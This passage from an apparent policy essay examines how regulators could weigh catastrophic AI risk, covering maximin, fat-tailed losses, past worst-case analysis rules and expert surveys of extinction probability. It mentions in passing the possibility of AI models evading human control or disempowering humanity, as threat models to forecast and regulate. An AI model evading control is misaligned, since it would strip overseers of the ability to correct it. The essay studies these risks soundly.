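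This dispute matters less for AI than for climate change. Many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within years or a few decades, and even at a 7 per cent discount rate, a loss ten years away keeps about half its value. Discounting matters much more if the analysis counts the later generations that extinction would prevent.

### Pairing numbers with a written case

Farber's paper is one of three proposals that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published in September 2022 for changing how the federal government handles catastrophic risk. In another, Phillips-Robins drafted an amendment to Circular A-4 that would require agencies to pair their calculations with the kind of written justification Farber recommends. The amendment would also draw attention to fat tails, where extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

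Phillips-Robins wanted to keep agencies from taking dangerous steps without considering the worst that could happen, and to keep reviewers from blocking useful safeguards by demanding precise evidence that nobody could have. He also had a practical reason to retain cost-benefit analysis, which is so entrenched in Washington that he thought an attempt to replace it with the precautionary principle would probably fail.

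For the AI rule, the written case would have to explain which step towards disaster the rule would block. This would correct the main fault of break-even analysis, which is that an agency can do the arithmetic even for a useless rule. The agency would struggle to write the explanation for such a rule. The amendment leaves open what should happen when the numbers and the written case support different conclusions.

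Phillips-Robins's other proposals would apply outside formal rulemaking. Under non-binding principles, agencies would keep registers of catastrophic risks in their fields and would not ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require each relevant agency to send OIRA an annual plan with expert estimates of those risks and proposals for reducing them.

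### Farber's methods for unknown probabilities

Farber starts with the harder case, where officials have several models of a danger and cannot tell which is right. People usually dislike that position. In a classic experiment, they can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from one that holds the two colours in unknown proportions. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they are betting on, which breaks the standard rules of rational choice. Farber thinks this caution is often reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger give completely different results, the people who built them may not understand the danger, and the truth may resemble neither model.

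Farber recommends considering a method called α-maxmin. Officials calculate each option's expected result under the most pessimistic and most optimistic models, then take a weighted average, with α as the weight on the pessimistic model. If α is 1, the method becomes maximin, and only the pessimistic model counts. With a lower α, officials also count what they would lose if the danger proved small and the precaution unnecessary.

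The method can give an answer for the imagined $10 billion testing programme, whose benefit was $50 billion if the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 and $500 million if it was one in 100,000. Suppose each probability comes from a different model, and officials cannot tell which model is right. The programme is worth its cost if

50α + 0.5(1 − α) > 10

which is true when α is greater than about 0.19. Officials who give the pessimistic model even a fifth of the weight should adopt the programme.

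That is more useful than an unexplained appeal to caution, but the result depends heavily on which models officials include. If they add one that puts the chance at one in ten, the benefit in the worst case rises to $5 trillion, and the necessary α falls to about 0.002. Any group that got an extreme model onto the list could practically decide the outcome. Farber discusses another approach, in which officials weight every model by its plausibility. This limits the influence of extreme models, but it requires weights that officials may be unable to assign under deep uncertainty.

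Agencies therefore need a standard for deciding which scenarios deserve attention. Farber proposes borrowing one from the rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies and judges already knew. Those rules required an agency to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered and summarise the credible evidence. They covered catastrophic effects of low probability if the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture. The exclusion of conjecture resembles the bar against purely hypothetical risks in *Pfizer*. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew these rules in 2025, though a future OMB could still copy the wording.

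### When the Supreme Court accepted an assumption of zero

An agency can also decide that a risk is too small to count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, for use each time it licensed a power station. It assumed that waste sealed in a permanent underground repository would release no radiation into the environment, although no such repository yet existed. An appeals court struck down the table because it left out the uncertainty about whether the waste would stay buried, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983).

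All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision. The Commission had examined the uncertainty openly and concluded that it was too small to affect any single licence. It had also overstated other risks in the same table, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before burial. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise, "a reviewing court must generally be at its most deferential".

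Phillips-Robins cites the Court's willingness to let agencies round small, uncertain risks down to zero as an example of how government neglects catastrophes. The ruling is narrower than that suggests, because the Commission had studied the danger before it chose zero. An agency that assumed without investigation that an AI catastrophe was impossible could not rely on the same reasoning. An agency that reviewed the evidence would be hard to challenge whether it chose zero or, if Congress had given it power to act on such a risk, one in 10,000. American judges, like the EU judges in *Pfizer*, are reluctant to decide which experts are right, and this helps whichever side controls the agency.

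### Risks that no agency owns

An agency that never proposes a rule does not have to quantify anything. Livermore considers this a bigger problem than the methods in Circular A-4. OIRA can stop or improve a proposal, but agencies decide what to propose. They respond to Congress, lawsuits, the White House and interest groups when they decide, without formally comparing costs and benefits.

Livermore argues that agencies often do too little, and he calls the picture of agencies always trying to regulate as much as possible a caricature. If that picture were accurate, the arrangement would work, because agencies would find every danger and OIRA would only have to reject the rules that cost too much. With car safety or air pollution, an established agency at least has the legal duty and the staff to notice a problem. A danger from advanced AI might involve weapons, computer security and public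 health at once, and each agency could reasonably treat it as another agency's job. Courts rarely correct this, since a judge who reviews one rule does not ask whether the agency should have worked on a more important one.

Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review in which OIRA would look for worthwhile precautions that no agency had proposed. An interagency group would help, and the public would have at least one chance to suggest risks and remedies. The review could lead to new regulations, research funding or recommendations to Congress. After dealing with a backlog of neglected risks, OIRA would repeat the review regularly.

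OIRA has done something similar before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up rules whose benefits appeared to justify the costs. Under President Obama, it had agencies search their existing rules for ones worth revising, which led to substantial savings. These exercises are evidence that OIRA can initiate work, but weaker evidence that it would judge AI risks well, because neither involved a danger with an unknown probability. Livermore also acknowledges that the office is overstretched and would need more money. The White House later extended review to independent agencies, which gives OIRA more rules to examine, but agencies still decide what to propose.

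### Has an AI rule ever had such an analysis?

In 2022, Phillips-Robins found no public cost-benefit assessment that put a value on regulating a hostile AI system. No federal AI rule since then appears to have had one. The two rules most likely to have had one came from the Commerce Department when the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, which gave advice on catastrophes, applied to proposed and interim final rules.

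In September 2024 the department proposed that developers report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The reports would have included the results of safety tests. The department was concerned about models that could help people make weapons or could evade human control, but it did not estimate the probability of a resulting disaster or the value of preventing one. It expected the paperwork to take about 5,000 hours a year, far too little to trigger a full cost-benefit analysis. In January 2025, before the department had made the proposal final, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

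A break-even analysis would have taken a few lines. At $200 an hour, the reports would cost $1 million a year. They would justify that cost if they lowered the annual chance of an event that killed one million Americans by one in 10 million. The department would still have had to explain how reporting to the government would lead to action that prevents a disaster.

The other candidate was a January 2025 rule that restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the most powerful models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The department justified it on national security grounds, including the danger that adversaries would use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, again without estimating the probability of this or how much the rule would reduce it. The restrictions could have cost American chip makers far more than the reporting rule would have cost developers,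 so a break-even figure would have been more informative here. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the department faced little legal pressure to produce one. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

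## Sunstein's worst-case rule and Weitzman's fat tails

A break-even threshold is little help to officials who cannot say whether their regulation would reach it. Maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. Cass Sunstein, who rejects the strong precautionary principle, has written several times since 2005 about when maximin makes sense, most recently with AI among his examples.

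### Sunstein's changing view of maximin

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators might do best to follow maximin when nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three broader reasons for precautions against the worst case: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. Only the third is a reason for maximin, since the first two call for calculating expected value properly and acting on it.

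By 2020 he was more sceptical. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He found it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected value may justify eliminating it.
- The probabilities have fat tails, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
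- Officials face Knightian uncertainty.

When officials know the probabilities and the expected loss is large enough, cost-benefit analysis already justifies the precaution and maximin adds nothing. The decision is harder when the distribution of losses has a fat tail or the probabilities are unknown (Knightian uncertainty), especially if the precaution is expensive.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's example

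Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue about justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would have. He thought maximin was an unusual rule that suited this choice for three reasons: the choosers cannot assign probabilities, or are extremely unsure of them; they care very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees; and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.

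The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to regulation. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chooser has no idea of the probabilities, risking being shot for an extra $50 seems foolish. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, that risk would cost $1 at the American value of a statistical life, and option A would be the better choice.

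Under Gardiner's version, which he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, regulators should take precautions against the worst case if the threat is realistic and all three of Rawls's conditions hold. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. The social theorist Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, which is a reason for caution in applying the argument to a new technology.

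The requirement that a threat be realistic is also open to objection. Phillips-Robins argues that officials cannot set a threshold of plausibility without probabilities, and that once they have probabilities they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. This is overstated, because the judges in *Pfizer* excluded purely hypothetical risks without using a probability, by asking for evidence of how the harm could happen.

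### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein begins with the weakest objection, that Rawls's argument for maximin is trivial. If people could remove a risk of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need Rawls's argument to see why. But real precautions are expensive. A country that applied maximin to climate change would spend enormous sums at once, and higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. Rawls's condition that people care little about the gains they give up is therefore rarely met, and anyone who wants to use maximin in costly cases has to drop that condition.

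Economists also objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible, while another offers a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which is absurd. In Phillips-Robins's medical version, a regulator must reject a drug that would save thousands of lives because there is a 0.001 per cent chance that trials missed a serious long-term danger. Sunstein replies that these examples all include probabilities, whereas the case for maximin assumes there are none. He concedes that the objection works when officials know the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

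Milton Friedman's deeper objection is that true uncertainty does not exist, because people's choices always reveal a probability. The bookmaker argument supports him. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and also 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells both collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way. To avoid such losses, people must keep their odds consistent, which means treating them as probabilities.

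Elster replies that being able to extract a number from someone is no reason to act on it. A political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on the figure. Sunstein agrees, and adds that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities about cars and strangers. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer. Elster and Sunstein have the stronger argument. Consistency protects people from the bookmaker equally well whether they put the chance at one in ten or one in a million, so it cannot show which estimate is right.

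The objection Sunstein finds most forceful is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range for the benefits, and a range may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. But the imagined AI testing programme would cost $10 billion and have benefits between $500 million and $50 billion, so the range does not settle whether to adopt it. Sunstein accepts that uncertainty this severe is exotic, but thinks that such cases do arise and that people are living with some now.

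### What precautions against AI could cost

Sunstein does not recommend maximin for AI without qualification, because eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He calls the best of these gains "miracles" and wants regulators to consider them alongside the worst cases. In one of his examples, a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a trivial loss. A society that spent heavily to remove every possible catastrophe might also have nothing left for less terrible dangers that were 90 per cent likely.

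Precautions can also create dangers, such as by delaying a cure for a disease. Phillips-Robins points out that few precautions rule out the worst case, which makes maximin useless for choosing among them. The imagined testing programme, for example, would halve the chance of ten million deaths, but the worst outcome with testing is still ten million deaths, plus the $10 billion spent on the tests. Someone strictly following maximin would therefore do no testing.

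Sunstein prefers a rough comparison without probabilities, in which officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by guarding against it. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse, the possible gains are similar and officials would lose relatively little by taking the precaution. A few months of testing could fit that description, since it would mostly delay an AI model's benefits rather than eliminate them, although people who died waiting for a cure would lose them completely.

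He is more willing to endorse precaution in his last paragraph than in the pages before it. He thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures, including against AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that some of these measures may prove unnecessary. He does not say which measures he would take, or how much of AI's benefits he would give up for them.

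### When American agencies had to analyse the worst case

American law once required officials to carry out part of maximin's first step. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Sancho and Wagner invoked against the LHC, requires a federal agency to describe the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality added a rule for cases where an agency could not obtain important information about a project's harms, or could do so only at exorbitant cost. The agency then had to weigh the need for the project against the risk. If it went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. It could then accept that risk, unlike a regulator following maximin.

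Yost, who had led the drafting of the rule, defended it in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983) as one for rare but important circumstances. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a 1989 law journal note, describes a dispute over a supertanker port in Galveston Bay, Texas, in which judges accepted environmentalists' demand for a worst-case analysis of a tanker losing its entire cargo. In Oregon, judges stopped a government herbicide programme until officials had analysed the worst case, because scientists did not know what level of exposure was safe.

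Critics told the Council that worst-case analysis had no clear stopping point, because anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable. The risk researcher Paul Slovic wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council first proposed a minimum probability, but withdrew the idea after objections that it would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. It was then concerned that judges were pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the usual limit on how much an environmental statement must cover (Council on Environmental Quality, 1985).

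The final amendment, by the Council on Environmental Quality (1986), dropped the worst-case analysis and the duty to weigh need against risk within the statement. It replaced them with the standard that Farber later wanted to borrow for Circular A-4. That standard still covered unlikely catastrophes, but only those with credible scientific support, and it required agencies to evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods.

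Environmentalists suspected another motive for the change. The law journal note argues that the old rule failed because it was too effective, forcing agencies to publish embarrassing facts about projects they favoured and giving opponents a strong argument in court. Of the 184 comments on the proposed change, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Agencies had an obvious interest in ending the requirement, but that does not answer Slovic's complaint that the requirement had no workable method.

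The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service expected the resort to reduce a herd of about 30,000 mule deer by up to 15 per cent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half. An appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis even though the Council had withdrawn the rule, reasoning that the duty came from older case law. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and deferred to the Council's new approach. It added that the statute forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so the Forest Service could lawfully have accepted the loss of the whole herd.

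Five weeks before that ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon described it as the first such accident in 9,000 tanker passages. Supporters of worst-case analysis treated the spill as proof that they were right, but the 1986 rule would also have covered such a spill, because oil tankers had run aground before. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the withdrawal of that rule, and agencies now write their own procedures.

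Under the 1978 rule, opponents of a federal permit for a large data centre might have demanded an analysis in which the AI trained there killed everyone. Officials could easily have named that worst case, but they would have learned little unless they also examined how it could happen and whether refusing the permit would make it less likely. The 1986 wording directed them towards such evidence.

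### A sum that never settles

Sunstein turned to maximin for cases where expected value seems to fail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used expected value throughout and still found that the worst cases could determine the result, because of fat tails. Phillips-Robins explains that share prices also have fat tails. The largest monthly rise in the American stock market between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, whereas the expected record under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16 per cent.

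Suppose a danger has a one-in-100 chance of killing 1,000 people, a one-in-200 chance of killing 3,000, a one-in-400 chance of killing 9,000, and so on, with each scenario half as likely as the one before and three times as deadly. The first scenario adds 10 expected deaths, the second 15 and the third 22.5. Each adds one and a half times as many as the one before, so the total grows without limit, although the chance that one of them will happen is only one in 50. If each scenario were instead a third as likely as the one before and twice as deadly, the additions would shrink and the total would approach 30.

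Weitzman proved something similar about consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy after subtracting the damage from climate change. Let C be future consumption, with today's level set at 1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, and in the standard formula its value is C^(−η), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on 1 per cent of today's consumption as it is to people now. The theorem concerns

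E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

which is how much people would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future. E means the expected value, and β is a discount for time.

If consumption growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, E[M] is finite, because disastrously low consumption is extremely improbable. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, and it may be larger than it looks. When they average over all the possible spreads, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which is almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. The probability of a fall of size y in the logarithm of consumption then shrinks roughly like y^(−(n+k)) as y grows, where n is the number of observations and k is the strength of prior knowledge. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(ηy). This exponential growth eventually outpaces the power-law decline in probability,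 so E[M] is infinite.

Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It depends on three conditions:

- Aversion to risk does not fade to zero as consumption approaches zero.
- The spread of possible outcomes is unknown, the evidence about it is finite, and nothing known in advance effectively excludes very large spreads.
- There is no limit to how far consumption can fall.

More research makes the extremes less probable, but no finite amount makes E[M] finite. The theorem therefore applies most strongly where people know least. Under it, being unable to estimate a small probability well is a reason to give that probability more weight, whereas people usually treat this as a reason to ignore it.

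### Any cap on the loss decides the answer

Losses are limited because nothing on this scale can be worse than the end of civilisation, and Weitzman used a limit to keep his results finite. He set a floor on consumption through a number λ (lambda), which works like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation. A value of about 100 times annual consumption per person would match ordinary estimates for individuals, but he thought the figure for civilisation could be much higher. With η at 2, his formulas imply that people would pay a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of the worst outcome. If q is 0.5 per cent, they would pay 83 per cent when λ is 1,000 and 33 per cent when λ is 100, and no experiment or market can show which value of λ is right.

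A cap has the same effect on the series of deaths. In this table, every scenario worse than the cap counts as exactly as bad as the cap:

| Greatest loss counted | Expected deaths | Value at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 478 | $4.8 billion |
| 8 billion deaths, everyone now alive | 13,600 | $136 billion |
| 10¹⁷ lives, Kent's figure for future generations | 5.7 million | $57 trillion |

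A $10 billion programme that eliminated the danger would fail a cost-benefit test if deaths were capped at one million, but pass easily if they were capped at eight billion, even though scenarios with more than a million deaths have a combined probability of only one in 6,400. Phillips-Robins thinks an arbitrary cap is still better than giving up on the calculation.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, whose climate models ignored most of these extremes, objected that Weitzman's assumptions imply an absurd fear of tiny risks. According to a summary published by Achgut, a German opinion site, he calculated that under those assumptions the world would be willing to pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. It actually spent perhaps $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. The low spending is weak evidence for his objection, because governments may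 be neglecting the danger. The $10 trillion is harder to defend, because a one-in-100-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.08 expected deaths, worth $800,000 at the American value per life.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models. If it gives extreme results for extreme losses, then Nordhaus's moderate conclusions also depend on a doubtful formula. Nordhaus's models estimated the damage from severe warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming. Other curves that fit mild warming equally well lead to much stricter limits on emissions. Nordhaus also disputed how Weitzman had combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Weitzman replied that even if this objection lowered the chance of a response above 6.4°C from 5 per cent to 2 per cent,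 he would still find the figure disturbing. Nordhaus's asteroid example is a good reason to reject unlimited losses, but it does not show where to set the limit.

### From climate change to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers that might be as bad as climate change, but did not analyse them. He judged such dangers by how much people know about them. Astronomers have studied asteroids' orbits and past collisions. Countless genetic combinations have already arisen through evolution, which gave him some confidence that modified crops would not overrun wild plants. He found much less evidence about rapid warming, and there is even less about AI systems more capable than people, so his warning about thin evidence applies to AI at least as strongly.

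Weitzman's mathematics transfers less well to AI. Climate damage increases with temperature, and scientists have published probability distributions for how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Weitzman could look at the tails of those distributions and point out that methane released from thawing ground might make them fatter. AI researchers have no comparable scale. Many of them also think of extinction as something that either happens or does not. The cap still matters enormously, but the calculation then needs only one probability and one loss, not a sum over a long tail of ever-worse scenarios.

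The two risks also differ in timing. Weitzman was thinking about roughly two centuries, with greenhouse gases that keep warming the planet long after people stop emitting them. An AI catastrophe could come much sooner and leave less time to learn from early mistakes. But a developer can switch off a model it still controls, which nobody can do with carbon dioxide already in the air.

His formula also gives very little weight to the benefits that Sunstein worries about losing. With η at 2 and λ at 1,000, life at today's level of consumption is worth 1,000 units and life with unlimited wealth is worth 1,001. People with those preferences would refuse a technology that offered unlimited wealth if it carried more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation. But they would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe from an AI system that removed a one-in-500 chance of a civilisation-ending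 pandemic.

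## Putting a number on an AI catastrophe

Any method that multiplies a loss by its probability needs an estimate of that probability. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of past failures. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so the published figures come from asking people what they think. Their answers range from less than one in 10,000 to near certainty.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

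*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About half gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

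A second, randomly chosen group answered a version that attributed the disaster to people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 per cent. That figure should have been lower than the first group's, since loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording mattered even more for questions about timing. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

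The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked almost the same question before the speakers began, gave an average of 50.5 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for two more years. Published researchers are not a neutral sample either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. But the people who know those ideas best often studied them because they found them alarming.

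### Superforecasters and the newer panels

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity. Participants included AI specialists and superforecasters, who are trained in forecasting and have done well at predicting events such as elections. Participants earned money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less.

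The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, which began with more than 300 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 under two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

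*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a different method with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They then saw one another's answers and reasons, and could revise their own in two further rounds. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Assuming that governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030.

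| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2.1% |
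| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |

All of these are medians except the last, which is a mean. The last figure is the highest, even though its deadline is the nearest, largely because its threshold is much lower. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. At $10 million per life, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. Using the 21.5 per cent in a calculation about ten million deaths would greatly overstate the danger. The 2026 panel's median probability for an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress.

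Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Superforecasters therefore think AI is likely to cause serious harm, but they doubt that the harm would reach the scale of a global catastrophe.

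Experts' forecasts of AI progress have tended to move earlier. Grace and colleagues reported a date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had given a year before. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Two years later, the median expert on the panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. These revisions make the panel's rapid-progress figures harder to dismiss, although people who underestimated the speed of progress have not necessarily underestimated the danger.

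### People who think a catastrophe is likely

Some well-informed people do not think an AI catastrophe has a low probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom, including 46 per cent from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, more than 95 per cent from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and less than 0.01 per cent from the AI scientist Yann LeCun. They do not all mean the same thing by doom, which can be extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Among 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders and agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of either outcome by 2100 was 25 per cent.

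Most of the arguments about tiny probabilities matter little to anyone who accepts such figures. If the probability of catastrophe were one in ten, the cost of the imagined $10 billion testing programme would hardly matter. The dispute would be about whether testing works and whether a stricter measure would work better. Fanaticism would not be a concern either, as Huw Price argued.

### Are these figures too unreliable to use?

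In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of any such probability. They reason that a state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that a forecast made without a sound method does not provide one. They consider three ways of justifying a probability and reject all three for extinction by AI.

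Inductive estimates rely on past cases, as when an insurer prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No past case resembles extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are poor substitutes, because neither helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The deaths AI has already caused are not much better as evidence. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that they are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

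Deductive estimates rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can calculate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a trustworthy model of either.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts at length, but mostly by speculating about what an AI system might do. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no forecaster's record could be good enough to justify trusting such estimates. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring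 rule, the two would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

That number is so large because the two hypothetical forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent. In principle, then, forecasters who exaggerate small risks can be identified. But nobody can show that skill at predicting dam failures or coups carries over to forecasts about superintelligent AI, so the lack of similar cases is the more serious problem.

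The essay also gives reasons to expect forecasters to overestimate the risk. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Price puts it on whoever dismisses an extinction risk, and neither choice follows from the quality of the forecasts.

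Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for unique or rare events. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities complement written scenarios and let people check who has predicted AI progress well. Defenders of forecasting can also cite Friedman's point that every decision implies a probability. This doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, but it means that people who refuse to use numbers are still judging how likely an event is.

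Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

The unreliability of these estimates matters more when a policy costs more. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even that implies 80,000 expected deaths, and a testing programme that halved the risk would be worth $400 billion, forty times its cost. If officials had good evidence that testing would work, they could approve the programme without deciding whether to believe the superforecasters or the specialists. They would have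 to decide before approving a halt to AI development that cost trillions.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to replace a single guess about doom with many smaller estimates. They think the difficulty goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can even list everything that might go wrong with AI. People also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has happened already. The proposed remedy is to imagine disasters systematically and then have insurance specialists estimate each one:

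1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have really happened, and publishes the result for decision-makers.
4. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

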